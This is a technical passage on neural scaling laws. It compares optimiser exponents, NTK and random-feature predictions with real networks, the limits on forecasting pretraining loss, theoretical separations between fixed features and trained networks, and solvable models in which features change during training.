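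ADANA's advantage grew with model size when κ was 0.85, as one would expect from a better exponent. When κ was 0.75, the advantage shrank with model size and was below 20% for the largest models. Undamped momentum was unstable, and κ = 1 gave no gain over AdamW with the same weight-decay schedule. The random feature model predicts both results. If 1/b were 0.85, b would be about 1.18, but Ferbach and colleagues say that explaining the role of κ in language models is still an open problem.

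Batch size complicates the comparison. The main experiments used batches of only 32 sequences for every model, and the argument for damping depends on gradient noise, which larger batches reduce. In preliminary runs with 256 sequences per batch, ADANA did badly on small models, which trained for fewer than 2,000 steps, but it improved with scale and eventually overtook Muon. The trend is promising, but measurements on larger models at the batch sizes developers use would be better evidence of a changed exponent.

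Muon seems to improve mainly the constant. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a given loss, and 2.01 times as much as a variant that treats the size and direction of weight vectors separately. The fitted exponents of all three methods were nearly identical, at about 0.05. According to Ramani and Jain, however, Wen and colleagues saw Muon's advantage over AdamW shrink from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They also report that Chen and colleagues kept the advantage at about 1.4 times up to a similar size by carefully scaling the optimiser's settings.

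Some scaling laws for optimisers assume that the exponents are the same for every optimiser. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fits the exponents on a reference optimiser, usually AdamW, and then adjusts only the constants for the others. This makes the fits more stable, but such a law cannot be used to tell whether an optimiser changes the exponent.

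## How far do real networks depart from the model's predictions?

If a network's features don't change during training, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of the untrained network is enough to predict how fast its loss will fall. Bordelon and colleagues made this prediction for the image task described earlier. It was right for linearised networks, but the loss of normally trained networks fell faster than predicted.

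### Measuring the exponents before training

For each of n sample images, we compute the derivative of the untrained network's output with respect to every parameter. The inner product of two images' lists of derivatives is the kernel value for that pair, and these values form an n by n matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues, divided by n, approximate the kernel's largest eigenvalues. They fall along a line of slope −b when plotted against their rank k on logarithmic axes.

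The exponent a also depends on the labels. The table's eigenvectors approximate the kernel's eigenfunctions on the n images, so projecting the labels onto them gives the share of the task that lies along each one. Subtracting the first k shares from 1 gives the part of the task that the top k eigenfunctions don't explain. This part falls as k^(−(a−1)), so its slope on a log-log plot gives a − 1. The slope has to come from values of k well below n, because n eigenvectors always explain n labels completely.

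Bordelon and colleagues obtained b ≈ 2.0 and a − 1 ≈ 0.15 for the image task this way, using CIFAR-5M images and Wide ResNets, a type of residual network, with different numbers of channels in the hidden layers.

An exponent of 0.15 means that the task is spread thinly over a huge number of directions. To halve the unexplained part, a model has to learn 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as many directions. That takes about 100 times as many features and about 10,000 times as many training steps, because the time needed to learn direction k grows as k². Compute is the product of features and steps, which explains the millionfold increase given earlier. This increase also agrees with the exponent for compute-optimal training, (a − 1)/(1 + b) = 0.15/3 = 0.05.

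The loss of the linearised networks followed the predicted C^(−0.05). The theory assumes that features are random mixtures of the base features, but these networks' features come from a real architecture and real images, so they may not be. The agreement is therefore evidence that the assumption introduces little error into the predicted exponent. The test is not very precise, though, because similar exponents are hard to tell apart on a plot. A thousandfold increase in compute should lower the loss by 29% if the exponent is 0.05 and by 34% if it is 0.06.

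Bordelon and colleagues also trained networks of several widths in the normal way, for 64 passes through the dataset. The loss of these networks fell with a substantially better compute exponent than that of linearised networks. A linearised network keeps the full network's initial features, so the improvement must come from changes in those features during training.

### Networks gain more from additional data

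In an earlier study, *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran compared small convolutional networks with the networks' own kernels and found a similar gap in how the error falls with the amount of data. The networks are tiny by today's standards, so the exact exponents are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison is still useful because its design leaves few explanations other than feature learning.

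They used two tasks with over 600,000 images each. The first was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M, whose images come from a generative model, and the second was to tell even from odd digits in photographs of house numbers. They used a Myrtle CNN, a compact image network with 64 channels in its first layer, for the first task and a five-layer convolutional network for the second. They scaled the weights in the way that leads to the NTK, and trained the networks and kernels with the same optimiser and settings. At infinite width, network and kernel would then be identical, so any difference between them comes from finite width.

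For dogs and horses, the classification error fell as a power of the number of training images. The table also shows how much more data is needed to halve the error at each exponent.

| Model | Data exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| NTK at infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK of the untrained network | 0.185 | 42 times |

The ratio of the infinite-width kernel's error to the network's grows by about 24% with each tenfold increase in data. A comparison at a single dataset size would not show this trend. Vyas and colleagues note that such comparisons had given mixed results, and that the ranking of two models can flip as the dataset grows.

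The gap also persisted when the network's width and training changed. The network's exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024. It rose to 0.333 when the learning rate was three times higher and fell to 0.262 when it was ten times lower. Full-batch gradient descent, training without momentum and training without early stopping gave exponents between 0.292 and 0.310. The infinite-width kernel's exponent stayed between 0.213 and 0.219. Some theories correct the NTK with higher-order terms of the expansion around the starting weights, but those terms did not close the gap either.

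Vyas and colleagues compared each network only with its own kernel, so another fixed kernel might do better on these images. Fixed features of any kind are provably inefficient for certain other targets. Vyas and colleagues also say that their results may not hold for every dataset and architecture.

### The kernel after training

The after-kernel is the NTK of a trained network, frozen and used to train a new linear model. When Vyas and colleagues trained the network and the linear model on the same images, the linear model's error was close to the network's. Changes in the kernel are therefore enough to explain the network's advantage.

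The kernel keeps improving as the network trains on more images, which makes the theory harder to apply. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on up to about a million images, then used each network's after-kernel (its kernel after training) to fit a linear model to only 500 images. The linear model's error kept falling as the network's training set grew.

No single after-kernel matched the network's data exponent of 0.307. The kernel of a network trained on 16,000 images had an exponent of only 0.103, and a kernel from a larger training set had one of 0.097. These exponents are lower than the untrained kernel's, but the kernels are not worse. Of the two, the kernel with the lower exponent also had the lower error. A likely explanation is that an after-kernel already contains much of what the network learned, so a few examples are enough for a low error and further examples add less. The network's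 higher exponent depends on having a better kernel at each dataset size.

### How long the kernel keeps changing

In 2020, Fort and colleagues reported that the NTK changes quickly in the first few passes through the data and slowly after that. If so, a theory could treat the early phase separately and assume a fixed kernel for the rest of training. Vyas and colleagues argued that the two phases appear because of how the results are plotted. If the kernel improves as a power of training time, it improves by the same factor between the 16th and 32nd passes as between the first and second. On a linear time axis, this looks like rapid change followed by almost none.

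To check this, they trained a Myrtle CNN on 64,000 images, extracted its kernel at many points during training, and fitted each kernel to the whole training set. For the first 140 batches or so, about half a pass through the data, the kernel hardly improved, and the network behaved much like a linear model on its initial features. After that, the error of the extracted kernels fell along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot. It was still falling after 32 passes, when the training error dropped below 5% and the experiment ended.

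Bordelon and colleagues followed the kernel of a Wide ResNet through 64 passes and found that its eigenvalues mostly settled early, while its eigenfunctions kept changing. The eigenvalue exponent b fell from 2.0 to about 1.4 and then stayed fairly constant, which fits the idea of an early phase. But the top eigenfunction explained more and more of the task, and a measure of the overall match between kernel and labels kept rising until the end.

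A smaller b means the slow directions are less slow. If a − 1 had stayed at 0.15, the drop in b would have raised the compute exponent from 0.05 to 0.15/2.4, or about 0.063. But the unexplained part of the task also fell more slowly with k than before training, which lowers the exponent. Bordelon and colleagues calculated the loss curve that the after-kernel's exponents imply, and the network's actual loss fell much faster than that curve.

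The growing share of the top eigenfunction may explain why. At any one moment, it lowers the unexplained part by the same factor for every k, which leaves the slope unchanged. But if this reduction grows throughout training, the loss curve gets steeper. The exponents of a kernel frozen at one moment can't include this effect, so predicting the network's exponent requires a theory of how the kernel changes during training. Encouragingly for such a theory, the match between kernel and labels followed nearly the same course for different random starting weights.

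### Where fixed kernels do match networks

A network behaved like its initial kernel during the first half-pass in the experiment of Vyas and colleagues, and it can also do so when it is very wide and has little data. They trained networks of increasing width on a fixed set of 4,000 images. As width increased, the error of the untrained network's kernel fell steadily towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The trained network's error was lower and also fell at first, but beyond a certain width it rose towards the same value. The rise was clearer for the house numbers, where they used only 1,000 images and widths of up to 4,096. In these experiments, the kernel best described the widest networks, which had higher error than some narrower ones.

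Nikolaou and colleagues looked for the width at which this transition happens. They trained three- and four-layer fully connected networks on small sets of handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 images. For each width, they measured the fractional increase in the trace of the NTK (the sum of its eigenvalues) during training. In wide networks, this increase fell roughly as the width to the power −0.8 for three layers and −0.7 for four, so doubling the width reduced it by about 40%.

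Nikolaou and colleagues also tracked the kernel's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions with substantial eigenvalues. It grew as a power of the width in narrow networks and levelled off in wide ones. In most cases, it levelled off at about the width where the relative growth of the trace began to decline. They take this width, about 500 for the digit and clothing datasets and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10, as the largest that supports feature learning. In the three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, however, the effective rank levelled off well before the trace's growth declined, so there may be several transitions at different widths.

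Language models are much wider than this. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the feed-forward layers are 14,336 units wide in Mistral-7B and between 18,432 and 73,728 units wide in Google's Gemma models. They suggest that kernel-like behaviour could matter for language models, but acknowledge that their numbers do not carry over directly to other architectures.

There are good reasons to doubt that language models are lazy. As Vyas and colleagues point out, networks and kernels are equivalent when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but language models train on far more tokens than their layers have neurons. Developers can also scale the weights and learning rates so that features keep changing at any width. The trace measures only the kernel's overall size, and a network can learn features without changing that size much. In the Wide ResNet of Bordelon and colleagues,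 the kernel's norm stayed about the same while its match with the labels improved a lot.

The experiments of Nikolaou and colleagues also show that we can learn little from a loss exponent about what happens inside a network. They measured an exponent of about 0.5 both when they widened networks and when they added data, but widening raised the effective rank at the point of lowest test loss, while adding data lowered it. They think a small network given more data has to discard the less useful directions. In the random feature model, N and P have nearly interchangeable effects, and neither can change the kernel's eigenfunctions in this way.

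The model predicts qualitative patterns better. Bordelon and colleagues trained residual networks normally on fresh CIFAR-5M images and found that a power law in training time plus a power law in width fits the loss well. The random feature model gives the same form with different exponents. In both the model and real networks, greater width speeds up training, and reusing data opens a gap between training and test loss. So frozen features are enough to produce the general shape of the curves, and the model's exponents are wrong mainly because real networks' features improve during training. Bordelon and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and say that explaining the exponents will require something like a theory of how the kernel evolves.

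### What a fitted exponent can forecast

Developers usually fit exponents to the losses of trained models, so their fits already include the effect of feature learning. Such a fit can predict the loss of a somewhat larger model without explaining why the loss follows a power law. Even if only the scale changes, the exponent may drift, as it did in the simulations of random feature models. The forecast also assumes that the data, architecture and training method stay the same, which they rarely do for long.

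In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from over 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023 that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given performance about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a three-year forecast that assumes fixed methods would overestimate the necessary compute by a factor of about 23, with a range of about 6 to 150 across the confidence interval.

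Much of this progress may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. This budget was small, and they measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. In the random feature model, changing the data changes the target and the eigenvalues, so both a and b can change. A developer who switches to a better dataset may therefore need to remeasure the exponent as well as the constant.

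The trend in pretraining loss can change suddenly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, covering 13 models tested on the same held-out code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A straight line fitted to the earlier models would have badly overestimated the later models' losses.

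This is a failure of extrapolation over time. It does not by itself contradict any scaling law, because a scaling law relates loss to compute, while the record relates loss to release dates. But a fixed law with steadily growing compute can't produce such a curve, because each year's fall in loss would be slightly smaller than the last. Either compute suddenly grew much faster, or the methods or data improved.

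We can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right, and both may be. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) attributes the jump to OpenAI applying two years of research all at once, then increasing scale several times after a long period of failing to scale up pretraining. gw considers this the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain.

Part of the jump could also be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the shape of the curve. He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which might distort comparisons between models, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, well before the acceleration.

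Even a correct forecast of the loss leaves out much of what a model will be able to do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In OpenAI's record, GPT-5.2 has nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

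## What can a model with fixed features provably not learn efficiently?

Some functions are easy for a neural network to learn but require an enormous number of features or examples in any model whose features stay fixed. The standard example is a function that depends on one hidden direction in a high-dimensional input. A network can align its neurons with that direction during training, while a random feature model is limited to the directions drawn at initialization. Several theorems make this difference precise, but most assume inputs with almost no structure, and the difference can shrink or disappear when the inputs are more like real data.

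### One degree at a time

If the inputs are lists of D numbers spread evenly over a sphere, any target function is a sum of a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves that a random feature model whose number of features N is well above D^k and well below D^(k+1) fits the parts up to degree k and nothing beyond them, however much data it has. With unlimited features, the same limits hold with the number of examples P in place of N. The result applies to each target separately, not only to the worst target in some class.

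The activation function's polynomial expansion must include every degree that the target needs. A ReLU without a bias is a linear function plus an even function, so no number of such neurons can represent a cubic. Ghorbani and colleagues shifted the ReLU slightly in their simulations for this reason.

The limit on examples applies to every kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs. The NTK of a fully connected network has this property at any depth, so adding layers doesn't help while training stays lazy. If the inner weights of a two-layer network can move a little, the same number of neurons can fit polynomials one degree higher, but the model then has D times as many trainable weights.

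### A cubic along one hidden direction

Let D = 100 and let the target be (z³ − 3z)/√6, where z = v·x and v is an unknown unit vector. We subtract 3z because 60% of the power of z³ is linear, and a model with a few hundred features could learn that part. The resulting target is almost purely cubic, and the test loss starts at 1.

On this sphere, the purely cubic functions form a space with 171,600 dimensions. As v varies, the targets cover that space evenly. N fixed features span at most N dimensions, so on average over v they can capture at most a fraction N/171,600 of the target. The same bound holds with the number of training examples, P, in place of N, because a kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of P functions K(x, x_μ), which depend on the training inputs but not on v.

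| N or P, whichever is smaller | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.42 |
| 171,600 | 0 |

The model needs so many neurons because random neurons point in all directions. A typical one has an overlap of only about 0.1 with v, and its cubic part is almost uncorrelated with the target. Training the output layer can only recombine these cubic parts, so to fit the target, the model needs roughly enough neurons to fit any cubic function.

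A network with trainable inner weights can fit this cubic with an error below 1% using only twenty ReLU neurons with biases, all pointing along v. Finding v is harder. The target moves a neuron towards v at a rate proportional to the square of the neuron's overlap with v, so at the start this rate is only about 1% of its maximum.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses this search for one-pass SGD. The number of examples the search takes grows as a power of D, and that power depends on the target's information exponent, the lowest degree above zero that the target contains (3 for our cubic). For all but the simplest targets, the search uses almost all of the data, and learning is fast once a neuron has found the direction.

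SGD needs far fewer examples to find the hidden direction when it reuses them. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that a two-layer network trained with reused batches can learn a polynomial of one hidden direction from a number of examples nearly proportional to D, whatever the information exponent. In its experiment with an information exponent of 3, repeated passes did clearly better than a single pass. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) also proves that repetition lets SGD overcome the limit set by the information exponent.

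In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) studied a network that trains on all its examples at every step, with added noise. At low noise, its neurons gather around the hidden direction. If the activation function suits the target, the final error is of order D/P, up to logarithmic factors. These theorems establish that the number of examples needed grows roughly as D for a trained network, compared with D³ for fixed features. They leave their constants unspecified, so they do not show that 100 examples are enough for our cubic.

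### Even a single neuron

Even a single neuron of the kind the network uses can be hard for a fixed-feature model to learn efficiently. If the neuron is a ReLU without a bias, most of its variance is linear, about 23% is quadratic and 2% is of degree four. With D = 100, a fixed-feature model can learn the linear and quadratic parts with somewhat more than 5,000 features, which leaves about 3.3% of the variance. To lower this to 1.3%, the model must learn the degree-four part, which lies in a space of about 4.4 million dimensions. For suitable activation functions, a single trained neuron learns a target neuron from about D log D examples, which for D = 100 is 460 times an unspecified constant.

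Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a stronger bound. Their inputs are standard Gaussian, and the target is one ReLU neuron with an inner weight vector of length D³ and a suitable bias. If a combination of N fixed features, with output weights no larger than u, reaches a squared error of 1/50, then

N u ≥ e^(cD)/(200 D⁴)

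for some positive constant c. Either the number of features or the size of the weights must therefore grow exponentially with D. The features can be almost anything, including the neurons of a deep random network. If they start with a random linear map of the input, the bound holds for every direction of the target neuron. For features of any other kind, the theorem guarantees only that some target neuron is hard.

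The proof uses a wave that oscillates many times along one direction. The wave's squared correlation with any fixed function is exponentially small when averaged over all directions of the wave, so fixed features can approximate the wave only if they are extremely numerous or have extremely large weights. But a sum of about 6D² ReLU neurons can form such a wave, so at least one of those neurons must also be hard to approximate.

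This seems to conflict with the previous calculation, in which 5,000 features got within 3.3%, but the two results require different accuracy. A weight vector of length D³ makes the target's outputs very large, so an error of 1/50 is tiny by comparison. Yehudai and Shamir also give a version with smaller weights, but for a weight vector of length one it covers only errors below 1/(50D³), which is 2 × 10^(−8) for D = 100. If the acceptable relative error stays fixed as D grows, a power of D features is enough for a ReLU without a bias, although the power may be large. The exponential bound limits what fixed features can represent, but few applications need that much accuracy. The polynomial bounds are more relevant in practice, since even D³ features are often too many to compute.

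### When the inputs reveal the direction

Kernels often do nearly as well as networks on real images, which is surprising if they can't even learn a cubic. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this by dropping the assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions. In their model, the target depends on only D_0 of the D directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance along each of these as along the others. The earlier theorems then hold with D replaced by an effective dimension,

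D_eff = max(D_0, D/r²).

For D = 100 and D_0 = 10, the requirement for a cubic target changes as follows. The last column gives orders of magnitude.

| Variance ratio r² | Share of variance in the relevant directions | D_eff | Features or examples needed (D_eff³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 18% | 50 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 36% | 20 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 53% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 85% | 10 | 1,000 |

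Once the relevant directions carry about half of the variance, the kernel does as well as one that uses only those directions. The random features still point in all directions, but the inputs have large components only along the relevant ones, so these components dominate each neuron's output. A trained network can still have some advantage. If the target depends on just one of the ten directions, the kernel still has to learn cubics in ten dimensions.

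Ghorbani and colleagues tested the explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The coarse, low-frequency structure of these pictures contains most of their variation and mostly determines the label. A two-layer network, its lazy version and a random feature model with the same number of parameters had similar accuracy on the original pictures. Adding noise to the fine detail, which makes the inputs vary more evenly in all directions, reduced the accuracy of all three, but the network's much less. In another experiment, they replaced the coarse part of CIFAR-10 images with random noise of the same covariance, so that only the fine detail was informative. A convolutional network lost much less accuracy than its kernel did.

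This is good evidence that the structure of the inputs accounts for much of the kernels' success. The model is crude, as the paper acknowledges, because a few linear directions don't capture all the structure of real images.

The variances of natural inputs fall gradually instead. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) found that an effective dimension determines the number of examples here too. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) calculated the learning curves for polynomial kernels when the variance of the j-th input direction is proportional to j^(−h), with h between 0 and 1. If the target mostly depends on the high-variance directions, learning its part of degree k takes about D^(k(1−h)) examples instead of D^k. For a cubic with D = 100 and h = 1/2, that is about 1,000 examples instead of 1,000,000. A target that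 depends on low-variance directions does not get this reduction.

### Building in a symmetry

Fixed features can also do better if their designer knows something about the target. For example, shifting an image sideways usually doesn't change its label. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, averaged each random feature over all shifts of the input, much as a convolutional network with global pooling does. For targets with this symmetry, averaging reduces the number of features and the number of examples needed by a factor of D each. With D = 100, only about 1,700 of the 171,600 dimensions of cubic functions are unaffected by shifts, and the model only has to fit those.

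Training an ordinary kernel on all shifted copies of each example gives exactly the same result as the symmetric kernel. But averaging an ordinary kernel's predictions over shifts after training brings no significant improvement. Symmetry also doesn't help with the hidden cubic, because shifting the input changes the cubic's value.

### Training only some of the neurons

Theorists usually compare models that train all of their inner weights with models that train none. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) derives error bounds for two-layer networks that train only some of their neurons. The bounds depend on how well the distribution of the random neurons matches the target. In one example with five-dimensional inputs and a poor match, a trainable neuron counts for as much as about 68 frozen ones. Making 4.1% of the neurons trainable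 then gives 90% of the improvement from training all of them.

These are upper bounds on the error of the best possible network, so they do not guarantee that gradient descent will find that network. Still, the training errors of real networks with up to 15 layers mostly followed a similar pattern. This is consistent with the hidden cubic example, where a few well-placed neurons do better than 100,000 random ones.

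### An advantage for every input distribution

The results on data structure raise the question of whether the provable advantage of networks depends on particular input distributions. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether, if gradient descent on a natural network can learn something under every input distribution, a linear model on fixed features can learn it too. Patel's *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) answered no to a related question, but with a specialised algorithm that does not train a network. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, then proved that the answer is also no for a two-layer ReLU network.

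The inputs in the proof are strings of m³ bits, divided into m blocks. Each block has its own hidden list of required bit values, and the label is positive if at least one block has all its required values. Barzilai trains the inner layer with a single noisy step of signSGD and then trains only the output layer. For a fixed error rate, the training time is at most exponential in m^(2/3), up to logarithms, for any input distribution. Any fixed set of features that can represent all these targets with a linear classifier must be exponentially large in m.

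The theorem establishes the network's advantage in principle, but that advantage appears only at enormous sizes. Even if every unspecified constant were 1, the network's bound would fall below the one for fixed features only with more than 100 million blocks. The comparison also favors the network because its architecture already matches the structure of the target, with each neuron receiving input from only one block.

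### Why a separation is not a gap in exponents

All these theorems compare how the resources needed for learning grow with the size of the problem, whereas a scaling exponent describes a single task. Two models can therefore have the same exponent even if one needs far more data. Suppose the labels of the hidden cubic contain noise of variance σ², and the fixed features are all the polynomials up to degree three. With enough data, this model's error is about 177,000σ²/P, while the error of a network that has found the direction is of order 100σ²/P. Both errors fall as 1/P, but the fixed features need over a thousand times as many examples to reach the same error.

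The network can also have a better data exponent than its infinite-width kernel, as it did in the dogs-and-horses experiment of Vyas and colleagues. To match a network trained on n examples, the kernel needs a number of examples proportional to n^1.44, where 1.44 is the ratio of the two exponents. If the two learning curves had equal constants, the kernel would need over 400 million examples to match a network trained on one million. This gap would not count as a separation in the sense of the theorems of Yehudai and Shamir and of Barzilai, which concern requirements that grow faster than any fixed power.

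Rizzi and colleagues connect the stage-wise learning curves of evenly spread inputs with the smooth power laws seen on images. When h is above 1, the effective dimension stays bounded as D grows, and if the target's power also falls fast enough across the input directions, the kernel's loss follows a power law with the classical exponent. Their analysis covers only fixed kernels, so it does not predict how much learning the features would improve the exponent.

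## Can a solvable model include feature learning?

Theorists have built several models in which the features change during training and the loss can still be calculated. Each is restricted in some other way, for instance in how long the features train or what form they can take. The model closest to a random feature model trains the inner layer for a single gradient step.

### One step on the inner layer

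In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) start with a two-layer network whose weights are all random. They update the inner weights with one step of gradient descent, then freeze them and fit the outer weights to fresh examples by ridge regression. The number of neurons N, the number of examples P and the input dimension D all grow in proportion. Without the gradient step, the network is a random feature model, which in this limit can learn only the linear part of its target.

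The step changes the inner weights of neuron j by approximately

η μ w_j β, where β = (1/P) Σ_μ y_μ x_μ.

Here η is the step size, w_j is the neuron's outer weight, and μ is the coefficient of the activation function's linear part. All neurons therefore move along the same line, though by different distances, so the change to the weight matrix has almost exactly rank one. The vector β is an average of the inputs, weighted by their correct answers. If the target depends on one hidden direction and has a linear trend along it, β estimates that direction.

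If the step exceeds a threshold, the weight matrix gains one singular value that stands apart from the rest. Ba and colleagues calculated how well the corresponding direction matches the hidden one. Suppose N = D, P = 4D, half of the target's power is linear, and there is no label noise. A step twice the threshold then gives a squared overlap of 0.5. Larger steps can raise it only to 0.67, because β contains sampling error. With ten times as many examples, the limit is 0.95.

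Even with a good match, the network needs a large enough η to learn the nonlinear part of the target. If η stays constant as the network grows, each neuron's weight vector moves by only about 1/√N of its length. Ba and colleagues proved that the step then lowers the test loss at any given ridge penalty, but the network still does no better than the best linear model. If η grows as √N, each weight vector moves by a distance comparable to its length. The neuron's output becomes σ(v_j·x + r_j β·x), where v_j contains the starting weights and r_j differs between neurons. The output layer can then combine many different nonlinear functions of β·x, which for certain targets is enough to beat a wide range of fixed-feature models.

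For intermediate step sizes, with η proportional to N^α, the test loss changes its behaviour at α = 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. At each threshold, one more degree of the polynomial in β·x becomes large enough to affect the loss. For 10,000 neurons, N^(1/4) is 10, N^(1/3) is about 22 and √N is 100.

A single step finds only one direction, and only if the target has a linear part. For the hidden cubic in the previous section, β contains nothing but noise. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, showed that a second step can overcome both limits. The second gradient contains several new directions,

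(1/P) Σ_μ y_μ (β·x_μ)^k x_μ, for k = 1, 2, and so on.

If the two step sizes grow as N^(α₁) and N^(α₂), the number of new directions that can stand out is α₂/(½ − α₁), rounded down. When α₁ + α₂ is below ½, no new directions can stand out, and taking two steps achieves no more than taking one step.

The new directions can help with a hidden cubic only if the second step reuses the first step's examples. With fresh examples, none of the new directions aligns with the cubic's hidden direction. With reused examples, β already contains a contribution from each x_μ, so β·x_μ includes the term (D/P)y_μ. The same kind of memory separates training loss from test loss in the DMFT equations. For k = 2, the new direction then contains an average of y_μ³x_μ, which can align with the hidden direction because the cubed labels have a linear trend along it, although the labels themselves do not.

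Moniri and Hassani confirmed this with 40,000 examples, 14,000 input dimensions and 20,000 neurons. The second singular vector of the weights aligned with the hidden direction when both steps used the same examples, but not when the second step used new ones. In this case, the useful signal is proportional to (D/P)², so it weakens as the number of examples grows.

These results identify what becomes learnable at the very start of training. They cover only one or two steps on inputs that vary equally in all directions, so they give no exponent for how the loss falls with training time.

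### Training the projection

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and colleagues go back to the randomly projected model and let the matrix A change. The model is f(x) = w·A(t)ψ(x)/N, where ψ(x) contains the base features. With unlimited data, its training equations are

dw/dt = AΛv,

dA/dt = γ w(Λv)ᵀ(A₀ᵀA₀/N).

Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, v is the error vector c − Aᵀw/N, and A₀ is the starting value of A. The constant γ sets how fast the features change. At γ = 0 the features are frozen, and the model reduces to the random feature model.

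The second equation is ordinary gradient flow except for its last factor, which restricts the features to combinations of the N features the model started with. Without this factor, a single feature could gradually turn into the target, so even a model with N = 1 would eventually fit everything and model size would not matter. Freezing A and inserting a trainable N by N matrix between A and w, initialized to the identity, gives the same model.

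DMFT still gives the whole loss curve, for both one-pass SGD and repeated data. But training is no longer linear, so the Fourier transform doesn't simplify the equations. The correlation and response functions depend on two separate times, and we have to solve for all of them together numerically.

### Where the new exponent comes from

For power-law eigenvalues and targets, a shorter argument gives the exponents. Suppose that N is infinite. As the model trains, its kernel changes in two ways. It gains a rank-one part that points towards the target, and all its eigenvalues grow by a common factor. Bordelon and colleagues show that the common factor has the larger effect on the loss late in training. Up to constants, this factor is

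g(t) = 1 + γ ∫ E(t') dt', where E(t) = Σ_k λ_k c_k v_k(t)

and the integral runs from 0 to t. E measures how much of the target the model has still to learn, and it falls with the same power of time as the loss.

If γ is small, we can estimate the integral from the lazy solution, v_k(t) = c_k e^(−λ_k t). As t grows, the integral approaches Σ_k c_k², the squared norm of the target in the kernel's function space. For easy tasks this norm is finite, so g levels off and the model trains faster only by a constant factor. For hard tasks the norm is infinite, and g keeps growing because the target requires ever larger output weights, which make the layer below learn faster.

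To find the exponent for hard tasks, suppose that E falls as t^(−χ), with χ below 1. Then g grows as t^(1−χ). Training for a time t with these growing eigenvalues has the same effect as training a lazy model for a time proportional to t^(2−χ). A lazy model's loss falls as the power s of its training time, so the loss here falls as t^(−s(2−χ)). This must be the same power that we started with, so

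χ = s(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2s/(1 + s).

For s below 1, χ is also below 1, as assumed. For s above 1, g stops growing and the exponent stays at s. Feature learning therefore nearly doubles the time exponent for very hard tasks, and the improvement shrinks as s approaches 1.

Bordelon and colleagues first reached this result by successive approximation. With s = 0.4, the lazy loss falls as t^(−0.4). If the kernel grows in response to that loss, the exponent becomes 0.64. This is too high, because the kernel grows less when the loss falls faster. Correcting for this repeatedly gives 0.54, then 0.58, and eventually 0.57.

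γ does not affect the exponent, but it determines when the new power law begins, which is at a time of about γ^(−(1+s)/(1−s)). For γ = 0.1, this is about 200 if s = 0.4, but a billion if s = 0.8. On tasks that are only slightly hard, the better exponent might never appear in practice.

Feature learning in this model only speeds up training. When model size or data is the bottleneck, the loss on hard tasks falls with exponent a − 1, as it does with frozen features.

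### What this does to the compute exponent

Only the time exponent changes, so balancing training time against model size gives a new rule for hard tasks. The last two columns give the exponents for the image task described earlier (b = 2, s = 0.075), calculated from the formulas rather than taken from the paper.

| | Frozen features | Trained A | Image task, frozen | Image task, trained A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
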